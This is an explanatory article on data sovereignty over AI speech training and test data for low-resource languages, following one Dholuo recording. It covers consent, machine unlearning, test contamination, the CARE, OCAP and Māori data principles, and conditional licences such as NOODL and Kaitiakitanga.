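# Data sovereignty and control of AI training and evaluation data in low-resource settings

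## What control over AI data means in low-resource settings

Data sovereignty is the claim of a people, community or state to decide how others collect, use and share data from or about it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces this claim in Canada to 1998, when Indigenous nations asserted rights over their own information against the federal government. The nations later wrote those rights down as the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). The CARE principles of 2019 make a similar claim for Indigenous peoples generally. States have mostly used law instead, particularly data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country or keep a copy there.

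Training data is the text, speech, images or records a model learns from. Evaluation data is the questions, prompts, reference answers and human judgements that testers use to find out how well it learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of evaluation data with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models.

A low-resource language has little digital text, speech or annotation for building and testing AI, however many people speak it. Researchers use the term loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found it applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found little agreement on what qualifies. Massoud and Ahmadi's own index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts that exist for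 each. Nearly three quarters score below 10, so scarcity is the norm. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) treats this scarcity as a state that outside factors cause and that a language can leave.

A low-resource setting is one where data, computing power, money or specialist staff for AI are scarce. A rural Kenyan clinic is a low-resource setting even if it keeps its records in English, a high-resource language. The shortage of staff especially limits testing. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) argues that the capacity to build models has grown faster than the supply of people qualified to judge them. Of Africa's 2,144 languages, Marivate counts at least 150 with any speech recognition, 64 in a major benchmark and 20 in a regional language model.

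### One recording, from speaker to product

Akinyi, an invented farmer, grows maize near Homa Bay in western Kenya and speaks Dholuo, a language with over 4.2 million speakers. A university is paying people to record themselves, and she talks into her phone for 36 seconds about a disease on her crop. The project is real, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gathered about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages, including 723 hours of Dholuo from 1,195 speakers.

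At collection, Akinyi can decline to register. Many contributors were uneasy about giving the project the ID and phone numbers it needed to pay them. The university's review board or the authority that issues national research permits could have stopped the work. Community leaders advised on the prompts, but each contributor consented individually. Only project staff can copy the file at this stage. Speakers earn 2,000 Kenyan shillings (about $16) per validated hour, so Akinyi earns 20 shillings (about 15 US cents) for her 36-second clip if a validator accepts it. Validators rejected between 6% and 17% of spontaneous recordings, depending on the language.

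If she had read a prepared sentence aloud, the owner of the text could also have refused. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in an earlier project that included Dholuo. Some contributors wanted to use the Bible, but two Bible societies hold the copyright in most of the local-language editions.

Next, a trained native speaker is paid 5,000 shillings an hour to type out what Akinyi said. The transcriber can reject the clip for noise, a second voice or going off topic. Akinyi has no part in this step. The project transcribed only about 60% of its spontaneous Dholuo speech, so her clip might never have been transcribed.

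The university then published the collection on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, under the licence CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material in return for credit. Users fill in a request form, which tracks usage, and a disclaimer prohibits surveillance, discrimination and exploitation. But anyone who has the clip can pass it on without the form, and the university can at most refuse new requests. Nobody in Homa Bay earns anything further, because the rates that Wanzare and colleagues list cover only the making of the dataset.

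*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes training a speech model further on 207 hours of this Dholuo speech. The model came from the American chip company NVIDIA, and another developer had already adapted it to Kenyan Swahili. The developer decides which recordings to use, and Gatere dropped every Dholuo clip longer than 39.99 seconds. Akinyi's 36-second recording stayed in, but it would have been dropped if she had talked for the full 90 seconds that the university's app allowed. The resulting training set holds 85,394 scripted clips and only 6,893 spontaneous ones, although spontaneous speech makes up most of the Dholuo collection. The money at this step goes to the company that rents out the processors. Gatere leaves the publicly available audio under the university's terms and does not redistribute it, but keeps the trained model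 private.

Microsoft Research, part of a much bigger company, did similar work to produce its *Paza* models. It tuned models from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI for Dholuo and five other languages, using both public and proprietary data.

Akinyi's clip might have ended up in a test instead, and she and her transcriber would have received nothing more for that use either. The university reserves 85% of the collection for training and divides the rest into three portions for development and testing, keeping all of a speaker's clips in the same portion. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 speech models on 199,438 clips in 39 African languages, including some clips from this collection. They work at Microsoft's laboratory in Nairobi, so the term "foreign developer" can fit a company better than the people doing the work. The open licence gives testers permission in advance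 to use the clips, but they also need access to the models, which the developers can refuse.

At deployment, somebody builds the model into a product, perhaps a phone service that answers farmers' questions. The operator sets the price, keeps the revenue and can switch the service off. Akinyi can refuse only by not using it. If she uses it, she gives the operator new recordings of her questions, on the operator's terms. She may also be among the first people to try it in Dholuo, because the field trials with farmers that Microsoft Research describes were in Kikuyu and Swahili.

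### Why control is strongest before release

Akinyi's position weakens quickly, partly because any digital file can be copied without loss. Anyone who downloads the clip has the same file as the university, and deleting the original leaves every copy intact. AI adds a further difficulty, since a model that has trained on the clip can be used without it. Training slightly changes a very large number of parameters (about 637 million in Gatere's case), and an engineer cannot simply look up which of them Akinyi's clip changed and restore their earlier values.

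The sure way to take out her influence is to train the model again from the start without her. Researchers measure cheaper methods against that standard. Write *D* for the training data, *S* for the part to remove, *A* for the training procedure and *U* for the removal procedure. In the definition that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out, *U* succeeds if, for every set *R* of possible parameter values,

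$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Probabilities come in because training involves chance, so that two runs on the same data give slightly different models. When ε and δ are close to zero, an observer could hardly tell the cleaned model from one that never had the data. Retraining meets the standard exactly, but the larger the model, the more it costs.

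Even perfectly removing someone's data may change a model very little. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a model retrained after two circles and a star are removed from its training set. It still recognises circles, because plenty of others remain, but fails on the star. Akinyi's recordings are like the circles, because another 1,194 people supplied Dholuo speech. A model retrained without hers would probably transcribe her about as well as before. Withdrawing alone may give her some privacy, but the model could still transcribe Dholuo. To remove that ability, the speakers would have to act together, which is a practical argument for collective control, whatever one thinks of the moral ones. They would also have to reach every other source of Dholuo speech. *State of NLP in Kenya* (Amol, Chimoto and colleagues, 2024) lists about 204 hours of Dholuo telephone speech in a package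 from IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services.

Models tend to memorise unusual examples more strongly. If a language has only a handful of recordings, one speaker's withdrawal would therefore matter more than it would for a widely recorded language, and so would a leak.

A developer who receives a removal request may offer something short of retraining the model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish between deleting a source record, blocking an output and changing the model's parameters, and none of these by itself proves that the record's influence on the model is gone. An outside party's confirmation of deletion does not prove it either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warned that people who treat removal and suppression as interchangeable misjudge what the methods can do for legal compliance.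 Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers still call both "unlearning" and then use tests that reward a model for not disclosing what it may still have learned.

Refusing to release a recording keeps it out of AI models. Once a model has been trained on it, removing its influence depends on whether the developer will pay for retraining and whether anyone outside the company can check the result.

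### Test data wears out

Evaluation data is just as easy to copy, but it loses its value once developers have seen it, whereas a training clip can be as useful to the tenth developer as to the first. A model that has trained on the test answers can repeat them without having learned the language. The presence of test items in a model's training data, called contamination, therefore inflates its score, so the owners of a held-out test set keep it away from developers.

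A test can become less reliable as an independent measure even when nobody cheats. Gatere never trained on the Dholuo test clips, but checked the model's score on them at several milestones and used the results to decide what to do next. The final model gets 33.98% of words wrong on those clips, and Gatere warns readers not to treat that figure as an independent measurement. For Kalenjin, another Kenyan language, the file Gatere used to choose between versions of the model turned out to include clips from the test portion.

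Muchai and colleagues face the same problem as evaluators. Their clips are public, and companies that build speech models do not always disclose their training data, so some models may have trained on the clips. They therefore advise using their scores to compare models, not to predict performance on new speech. They do not estimate how much this inflates the scores.

A language community may therefore want to release its training data widely, so that more developers can build models that understand Dholuo. It may also want to withhold its test data, which can no longer be used to check those models once it is widely released. Wanzare and colleagues keep 5% of their collection as a hidden test for this reason.

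### Four meanings of control

People who ask for control over AI data may be asking for any of four things, and getting one does not bring the others.

They may want to decide where the data is stored. Localisation rules are meant to address this, but a server in Nairobi would satisfy a rule that required only a local copy, and such a rule would not restrict copies held abroad.

Which country's law applies to data may matter more than where the data is stored. A state can act on data that has already left the country. South Korea's data protection authority, for example, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without the required safeguards, as Yew and colleagues note. Conversely, a foreign company that keeps data on a server in Nairobi still answers to courts in its home country.

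Permission is another separate matter. Akinyi gave permission to the university, which then gave everyone much broader permission. The university could have granted narrower permission. The lead researcher of AfriVoices-KE also ran a smaller Dholuo project, the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's *DhoNam* (2025), whose terms forbid users to re-host the recordings.

Finally, a right to train or test a model with data is worth little to someone who lacks the processors for training or access to the model for testing. Testing takes much less computing power than training. Muchai and colleagues could run all 52 of their models on a single graphics processor because the developers had published the models. When a company keeps its model on its own servers, testers usually have to send their questions there, which gives the company a copy of them. Companies now also sell governments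 "sovereign" clouds and data centres, and Yew and colleagues worry that the sellers will end up deciding what "sovereign" means. A government that buys one may control where its data is stored but still depend on the vendor to run the machines.

Whether control over location, law, permission or computation makes an AI system safer depends on whether it makes missing safety tests more likely to happen and bad results harder for the operator to ignore. Suppose Akinyi asks the phone service how much pesticide to mix into a tank, and the model mishears the number. Storing her old recording in Kenya would not have prevented the error. A test of spoken quantities, designed by people who know how Dholuo-speaking farmers say them, might have, provided that the operator had to act on the result. It is easy to leave such a gap in testing. In the latest version of the Kalenjin data, Gatere removed every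 clip whose transcript contained a digit, because it was often unclear what the speaker had said. A score on the remaining clips doesn't measure how the model handles the removed ones.

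## The CARE principles and collective control by Indigenous peoples

A people acting together has more leverage over a speech model than one speaker who withdraws a recording. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) describe what anyone holding data about an Indigenous people owes that people as a group. Indigenous researchers and their allies drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in September 2019.

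The CARE principles were drafted in response to the open-science movement. Since 2016 many archives have followed the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. To follow them, an archive gives each dataset a permanent identifier and a searchable description, states the terms of access and uses a standard format. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that FAIR does not require open data. An archive can follow it and still restrict access.

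The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) criticizes FAIR's supporters for pushing for more data sharing "while ignoring power differentials and historical contexts". For example, a linguist might have taped village elders in the 1950s without telling them that the tapes would go abroad. An archive that now catalogues the tapes properly and publishes clear terms of access would be following FAIR, even if the elders' descendants had no part in setting those terms.

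Such cases are common because non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) defines Indigenous data broadly to include information about a people's lands, its individual members (such as health and census records) and its shared culture (such as oral histories), regardless of who collected it.

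The claim has some support in international law from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a non-binding resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Article 31 recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions, but doesn't mention data. The alliance makes that link by counting the heritage in a people's languages, knowledge and territories as Indigenous data. On this reading, the declaration covers a recording of an Indigenous language, but the speaker could not sue a foreign developer under the declaration alone.

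The UN has no formal definition of Indigenous peoples and relies mainly on self-identification, as Imperial College London's *Understanding the CARE Principles* (2026) explains. It is therefore largely up to Luo communities to say whether CARE covers Akinyi's Dholuo recording. Carroll and colleagues think the principles could also serve minority groups and other communities that want a say over data about them.

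### Twelve sub-principles

Each of the four principles has three sub-principles. These are worded generally, so the duties below are examples of how a university with a collection of speech recordings could meet each one.

| Sub-principle | A duty for the university |
|---|---|
| **Collective benefit** | |
| C1. Inclusive development and innovation | Help the community use the recordings for its own projects, such as a local speech recogniser |
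| C2. Improved governance and citizen engagement | Give community leaders findings they can use to plan and judge services |
| C3. Equitable outcomes | Return a fair share of any income or other value |
| **Authority to control** | |
| A1. Recognising rights and interests | Obtain free, prior and informed consent from the people as a group as well as from each speaker |
| A2. Data for governance | Give the people's governing body access to the recordings |
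| A3. Governance of data | Follow the people's own rules on who may use the recordings |
| **Responsibility** | |
| R1. Positive relationships | Stay in contact after collection, and let the community judge whether a use respects its dignity |
| R2. Expanding capability and capacity | Train community members in data work and help to fund their equipment |
| R3. Indigenous languages and worldviews | Pay for material that speakers compose in their own language, not only translations |
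| **Ethics** | |
| E1. Minimising harm and maximising benefit | Let the community assess harms, and avoid describing it by what it lacks |
| E2. Justice | Seat the community's representatives on the committee that decides |
| E3. Future use | Record where the data came from, why someone collected it and what limits apply to reuse |

Carroll and colleagues argue that a single measure may serve only one of the four CARE principles, but an institution has to address all four before it can call its process "CARE Full". A developer who pays speakers well but gives them no say in decisions has met part of the first principle (collective benefit) and none of the second (authority to control).

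The principles do not settle who may decide for a people. Carroll and colleagues give the right to decide to Indigenous peoples and nations, and distinguish them from Indigenous charities, clinics and businesses, which have no sovereignty of their own. This works for a people with a recognised government but is harder to apply to Quechua speakers, who live in several South American countries and have no common government.

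### Authority and possession

The Canadian OCAP principles go further than CARE by requiring possession. Under OCAP, as *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) summarises it, communities must own, control, access and possess the data about them. Possession means physical control, with the files kept by the First Nation itself or by a body accountable to it.

Carroll and colleagues want Indigenous peoples to set the rules for their data and take an active part in decisions about data "held by other entities". However, the CARE principles do not include possession. Principle A2 gives a people access to its data, but a university that holds the data can continue to store it.

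The six Māori data sovereignty principles set out by the Māori network Te Mana Raraunga also centre on authority. Brown and colleagues translate them as authority, connections, obligations, collective benefits, reciprocity and stewardship. Under the first, *rangatiratanga*, Māori make the decisions about collecting, using and sharing Māori data. The last, *kaitiakitanga*, treats data as something to care for rather than simply own, which differs from OCAP's starting point of "ownership". None of the six requires Māori to hold the files, although in its more detailed rules the network prefers storage in New Zealand where possible.

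The difference between possession and authority matters when a developer asks for data. A First Nation with the only copy of a recording can refuse by doing nothing. A people with authority over a recording in a university archive depends on the archive to honor its refusal. But possession protects much less once other copies exist, and outsiders already hold most Indigenous data. A people can still claim authority over copies it will never get back, which may be why the CARE principles call for authority.

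### Turning principles into working rules

The most direct way to exercise authority is to review each request for the data. The Human Ecology Group at the University of Zurich does this with data about the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of lowland Bolivia, as it explains in *Not All Stress Is the Same* (2026), a study of stress hormones. Researchers who want to reuse the data must apply and state the exact use, how they will protect privacy, how the communities might benefit and how they will avoid stigmatising readings of the results. They also need approval from an ethics board, and an advisory council that includes Tsimane community members reviews the request. Permission for one study therefore does not carry over to the next. A council can manage this for a small number of academic requests, but it would struggle with an open speech dataset that thousands of developers download.

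Many communities have no such council. According to *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* (2026), only the ethics review board in northern Norway has a formal way to secure collective consent for research involving Sámi people. Elsewhere in Sápmi, the Sámi homeland in northern Europe, researchers largely decide for themselves whether to seek it.

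A council can only review requests for data that people know exists. The New York Botanical Garden has over 20,000 plant specimens from Australia, and its records name the collector and the species but not the people whose land the plant came from. An Aboriginal-led team has tried to identify those peoples by mapping where the plants were collected, according to the conference programme entry *The CARE Data Maturity model in practice* (SciDataCon, 2025).

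A new technical standard should help data collectors avoid such gaps. In November 2025 the engineering standards body IEEE (2025) published IEEE 2890-2025, a recommended practice for recording the provenance (origin and history of use) of Indigenous peoples' data. Stephanie Russo Carroll, the lead author of the 2020 paper, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard applies to "data actors", which include machines and algorithms, but Baker (2025), in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*, reports that it makes the people in charge responsible for them. A company that followed the standard would therefore be responsible if its web crawler failed to record where a text came from. The standard is voluntary, though, and a provenance record is useful only while it stays with the data. Someone who copies the text out of a document can easily leave the record behind,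 and a trained model's parameters do not store one for each recording it was trained on.

Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, supplies a simpler tool, labels that a community can attach to data to explain its customs and conditions. SciDataCon's *Implementing the CARE Principles for Datasets with Local Contexts Labels* (2025) reports that Ocean Networks Canada, which runs ocean observatories, has been building these labels into its data repository so that its Indigenous partners can state how others may reuse data the partners collected. Users can see from a label what the community expects, but the label doesn't prevent them from downloading the data.

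Members of the alliance are developing a CARE Data Maturity Model, a list of indicators that institutions can use to compare their own policies, practices and relationships with the principles. In October 2025 they were still asking for comments on it. Rezende, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Modelo de Maturidade de Dados Científicos de Pesquisa baseado nos Princípios CARE*, found that several of its indicators offer guidance but no way to measure progress. Their version for Brazilian institutions has four categories under each principle, with indicators that score 0 if a practice is absent, 1 if it is in development and 2 if it is fully in place. They have not yet tested it in any institution.

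### What repositories do in practice

Policymakers have taken up CARE faster than archives have. It informed UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science and the research ethics code of Australia's national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies. Rezende and colleagues found little evidence that institutions have built it into how they manage data.

In *Bridging FAIR and CARE in ETD Metadata* (2025), Rai and Mishra tried to measure the gap in nine large repositories of university theses by asking three chatbots to score each repository's public records. ChatGPT gave most of them 12 to 14 points out of 16 for FAIR and only 1 to 4 out of 10 for CARE. These scores are weak evidence. DeepSeek gave the British repository EThOS zero on every FAIR item, while Grok gave it full marks on six of the eight. The chatbots also had access only to public pages, so they would have missed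 a private agreement between a university and a tribe. And the rubric gave points for "authority to control" when individual authors could restrict their theses, although CARE is about collective authority. Results were more consistent for tags identifying Indigenous or other communities, which ChatGPT found in only two repositories and Grok found in none.

*A scan of Indigenous data in an institutional data repository* (2025) found that the University of Minnesota's open repository had no formal policy for Indigenous data and accepted it through informal arrangements, such as asking for an agreement between the researcher and the tribal agency. In New Zealand, where Māori scholars have developed some of the most detailed principles anywhere, Brown and colleagues report that universities cannot track the Māori research data they hold and do not know how much there is.

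Part of the reason is a lack of resources. *The Challenges of Implementing and Operationalising the CARE Principles* (2026) lists shortages of computing infrastructure, skills, funding and metadata, which affect Indigenous communities as well as researchers. An archive can use software to assign permanent identifiers, but a relationship with a community takes people and time, which are hard to fit into a three-year research grant.

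### CARE applied to a training set

Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation project, publishes speech that volunteers record. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) reports 191.1 hours in Quechua languages, including 12 hours of Puno Quechua from southern Peru, and lists Indigenous data sovereignty as a topic for future research. Suppose another project applied CARE to Puno Quechua from the start, and a foreign company then wanted the recordings to train a speech model.

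1. Before anyone records, the project finds out who can speak for Puno Quechua speakers and agrees the rules with them (A1, A3).
2. Those representatives consent for the group and each speaker consents individually. Both know that a company may train AI on the recordings and sell the result (A1, E3).
3. Speakers compose the prompts in Quechua, and the project trains and pays local people to check the recordings (R2, R3).
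4. The project stores the recordings with a provenance record and gives the community a copy (A2, E3).
5. The company applies for access. It describes the model and the product, and says whether it will publish the model's parameters. The representatives can refuse or set terms, such as free use in local schools (A3, C3, E2).
6. After training, the company reports back on how well the model works and what the community has gained (R1, C2). It applies again if it wants to use the recordings for something else (E3).

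The fifth step cannot work if the recordings are already public, because the community can no longer weigh each request. CARE does allow communities to choose open release. Carroll and co-authors wrote in 2021 that data should be "as open as determined by Indigenous communities", as quoted by Imperial College London.

The sixth step depends on the company's honesty, because the community may have no way of seeing what the company does with its copy. If the community finds a breach, it still has to get its data removed from a trained model. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada once demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. Deleting the data from every repository would not change any model already trained on it.

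Projects often handle early steps such as consultation and consent well, but postpone later ones such as community control. *Oral to Web* (2026), which documented minority languages of Bangladesh, held community meetings at every site, recruited speakers and validators locally, and obtained informed consent from all of them. The project then put the material on a public government website and left community control and the right to withdraw data to future phases, by which time anyone may have copied the recordings.

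### CARE applied to a test set

Suppose the company next wants to test its model on Puno Quechua. It needs recordings that were not used to train the model, accurate transcripts and people to judge the output. Marivate notes that communities often do this kind of work without matching pay, recognition or influence over the models. Under CARE, communities would also help choose what the test covers. For example, representatives might ask for calls to a health line to be included, because the results would help them decide whether to let the clinic use the model (C2).

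Checking data is a much smaller role than governing it. In Gatere's project, a Kalenjin speaker confirmed that markers such as "(pause)" in the transcripts were notes, not spoken words. This improved the data, but Gatere acknowledges that such review does not replace broad community governance. Azin and colleagues involved a community much earlier. They worked with Inuit partners to define nine areas of Indigenous knowledge, then used language models to find passages about them in 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic. Specialists with close ties to Indigenous communities checked the output, but the community itself has not yet validated it.

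OCAP is better suited than CARE to storing the test, because formal authority over a test set cannot stop developers from training on it once they have a copy. The representatives would do better to keep the only copy and give the company its scores but not the questions. They could still publish the scores and the method, which would provide some of the openly available evidence that the alliance expects under the responsibility principle.

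Under E1, ethical data must not portray a people in terms of deficit, but a chart that ranks Puno Quechua last among forty languages can make the language look like the problem. The company could instead use the same scores to show which models work poorly for Quechua speakers. E1 also leaves it to the community to assess the harm a publication might do. Leaders who have a deal with the company might use this power to hold back a bad result that patients at the clinic need to know about.

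### Developers who have not adopted CARE

CARE's main weakness is that it binds only those who adopt it. A company can scrape Quechua text from the web without agreeing to the principles, and no court will enforce them on their own.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance says CARE was always meant to work alongside other rules. Its July 2025 communiqué, *CARE Directs Us Home*, presents CARE as a minimum standard for all Indigenous data, including data that institutions collected long ago. Where a people has written its own rules, those rules come first. The communiqué lists many examples, including the Karuk Tribe's research policy in the United States and the Sámi principles on ownership and data access. Communities without their own rules can use CARE as a starting point. An institution is then accountable to a particular people, who can say whether it has met its commitments.

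Local rules can also have legal force that CARE lacks. The Nunavut Research Institute licensed research by Azin and colleagues after they had formed a partnership with Inuit groups in the Canadian territory of Nunavut. A licensing body can stop researchers who need to visit a community, but it has no such power over a developer in another country who downloads the published papers.

Carroll argues that the IEEE standard gives Indigenous peoples something to cite when they assert their rights, and a basis for later policy. This has begun to happen with genetic data. *Indigenous microorganisms and benefit sharing* (2026) reports that, under a recent decision of the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, those who run public databases, tools and models that depend on genetic sequences should act consistently with CARE. The decision covers organisations that never adopted the principles,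 but it does not require them to comply. *How can biological databases support the new UN mechanism for benefit-sharing* (2026) recommends engaging with CARE "where feasible" and keeping access free and anonymous, but communities cannot approve each use if users are anonymous.

A community may gain more control by binding the organisation that holds its data. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech AI, recommends data trusts, which hold recordings for a community and manage its consent over time. If recordings have not yet been released, a trust can require every developer to sign a contract before receiving them, whether or not the developer has heard of CARE. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media wrote its own licence, the Kaitiakitanga licence, to govern the use of its language data.

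## Licences that put conditions on African and Māori language data

A licence makes lawful something that the licensor could otherwise forbid. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) takes this definition from a seventeenth-century English case. The definition limits what a community can achieve with a licence. Nobody can license a language, because nobody owns the words, but whoever makes a recording or compiles a dataset usually has some rights in it through copyright, data protection law, confidentiality or contract, and can permit its use on conditions.

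Most data licences rely on both copyright and contract. Copyright binds everyone, but it covers only certain acts, mainly copying and adapting, and every country makes exceptions to it. Contract terms can restrict almost anything, though only for the people who agreed to them. For example, a developer who accepts a dataset's terms before downloading it is bound by a contract. If the developer then passes the file to someone who hasn't accepted the terms, the community can usually enforce only copyright against that person.

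### Te Hiku Media and Whisper

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, is based in Kaitaia in the far north of New Zealand and belongs to the local iwi (tribes). It needed recordings with matching text to train software that could transcribe its archive of Māori speech. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people read Māori phrases aloud on a website. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded some 200,000 phrases in ten days, more than 300 hours of speech. The first recogniser Te Hiku trained on these recordings was 86% accurate. Te Hiku later reported 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that switches between Māori and English.

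The station did not publish the recordings. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori principle of guardianship, organisations that want access must agree to respect Māori values, keep to the uses that speakers consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori. *noodl* (Tarkowski, 2026), a study of data licensing for the European think tank Open Future, quotes the licence's reason for refusing ordinary open release: "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Te Hiku objected to open data because few Māori had the money and equipment to profit from it, while large companies had plenty of both. It was willing to use open software, and trained its first speech recogniser with an open-source toolkit from Mozilla.

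In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours that OpenAI labelled as Māori. Four members of Te Hiku's team replied in January 2023 with an essay, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. They asked where the company had found the Indigenous recordings, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build a model from them and release it to everyone.

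Whisper's training data may include less than 1,381 hours of Māori speech. OpenAI's paper on Whisper reports that most of the supposed Welsh translation data was English audio that software had mislabelled, and the same automatic sorting produced the Māori figure. The objection holds whatever the exact number, because OpenAI has not published a list of the sites it used, so Māori speakers cannot check whose voices are in the model.

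The Kaitiakitanga licence gave Te Hiku no obvious way to stop this, because it covers the recordings Te Hiku holds, and other people had put Māori speech on the web under different terms or no terms at all. Te Hiku's archive is safer because outsiders have no copy of it, and the licence sets the terms on which Te Hiku might share a copy with them.

### The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, clause by clause

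African researchers turned to conditional licences after a copyright dispute over text they had used. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, had built translation tools with JW300, a large multilingual collection of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses. *AI for Good Case 1*, from the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes how copyright and contract problems made the network give up the collection and turn to text that communities produced themselves. The talk *The NOODL license* traces the licence partly to this dispute and to the influence of Vukosi Marivate, the University of Pretoria computer scientist who wrote about the shortage of annotators.

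Legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) in 2024 with other researchers. Its terms, set out in CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, depend on the user's country. Users from developing countries, defined as all countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income, receive a free, irrevocable licence to use, modify and share the data within developing countries. Users from high-income countries can also have the data, but they take on more obligations in return.

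Everyone must give attribution by keeping the creators' names and the copyright notices with the data. This is harder when hundreds of people have contributed, so the project also offers a "split sheet" on which contributors record at the start what each did and what percentage of the credit or income each should get.

The share-alike clause requires anyone who shares an adapted version of the dataset, such as a cleaned, translated or annotated one, to use the same licence or a compatible one, without adding restrictions. They must also check where the recipient is before sending it to a country outside the developing group.

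The licence requires only users in high-income countries to share benefits, by returning money, access, training or other value before they use the data. It does not set an amount, so the dataset's provider decides what to ask for, which could be a royalty, time on a company's processors, or jobs for the dataset's makers on the resulting product. Tarkowski finds the benefit-sharing terms underdeveloped and wants more worked examples. The licence does not require providers to consult the language community about what to ask for, although its creators expect them to.

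A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically but gets it back by correcting the breach within 30 days. Licences also end for users in a country that stops qualifying as developing, but those users have five years to comply before they become liable for infringement.

Accounts of NOODL differ on whether users in a developing country may sell a product in their own country. Okorie and Omino write that such users can sell only outside Africa and the developing world, so that they do not charge their own communities, and CIPIT repeats this. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, and CIPIT's source for the rule is an explanatory leaflet, not the licence itself. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reflects a third reading, releasing Setswana data under NOODL with an instruction that all commercial users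 contact the creators first. A start-up would be wise to get the provider's answer in writing.

### Three users of one Dholuo dataset

DhoNam, the Maseno centre's collection of Dholuo speech, was the first dataset to use NOODL. The people who helped make it chose the licence in workshops where they designed the terms of sharing. Suppose Akinyi's 36-second clip about her maize were in DhoNam and three developers wanted to train a speech recogniser on it.

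A start-up in Nairobi can begin at once, because Kenya is not a high-income country. It must credit the contributors and publish any corrected transcripts under NOODL, but it does not have to provide any benefit in return. However, if the rule described by Okorie and Omino is binding, the start-up cannot sell the recogniser to farmers in Homa Bay, which would defeat the purpose of making one in Dholuo.

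A laboratory in the United States has the same duties to give credit and share alike. It must also agree on a benefit with the dataset's provider and deliver it before training starts. The provider might ask for free use of the recogniser in Luo clinics, or for processor time that the university could not otherwise afford. If the provider asks for too much, the laboratory can decline to use the dataset.

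A laboratory in China must give credit and follow the share-alike term but does not have to provide any benefit, because the World Bank did not class China as high-income when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026. Tarkowski points out that this is odd for a licence meant to respond to concentrated power in AI, since China has some of the world's largest AI companies. If China were reclassified as high-income, its laboratories would still have the five-year grace period.

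The Chinese exemption could also help the American laboratory. Suppose the Chinese developer trains a model on DhoNam and publishes the parameters. If the model does not legally count as an adapted version of the dataset, the American laboratory can download it and get much of the value of the recordings without owing anything. The laboratory might also try using a Kenyan subsidiary, but the licence defines its favoured users as citizens and residents of a developing country, which is easier to apply to a person than to a branch of a multinational.

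The Esethu licence avoids the Chinese exemption by distinguishing African users from everyone else, so the American and Chinese laboratories both count as outsiders. Lelapa AI, a South African research company, developed it after members argued, during the consultation on NOODL, that there are also large differences in power within the Global South. A university in Bolivia or Bangladesh, however poor, would also be an outsider under Esethu, whereas NOODL would treat it like the Nairobi start-up.

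Both licences use a developer's country as a stand-in for its wealth and equipment. This rule is easy to apply, but it favours a rich company in Lagos over a poor student in Lisbon. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one option, and suggest that some datasets may need terms that vary by sector. Health records, for example, could have stricter terms than word lists.

The American laboratory's willingness to pay also depends on what else it can get. Dholuo speech is available on at least four sets of terms:

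| Collection | Licence | What a US company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings on Common Voice | CC0 | Nothing, not even credit |
| AfriVoices-KE | CC BY | Credit |
| Google's WAXAL | CC BY-SA | Credit, and the same licence on adapted versions |
| DhoNam | NOODL | Credit, share-alike and a benefit agreed in advance |

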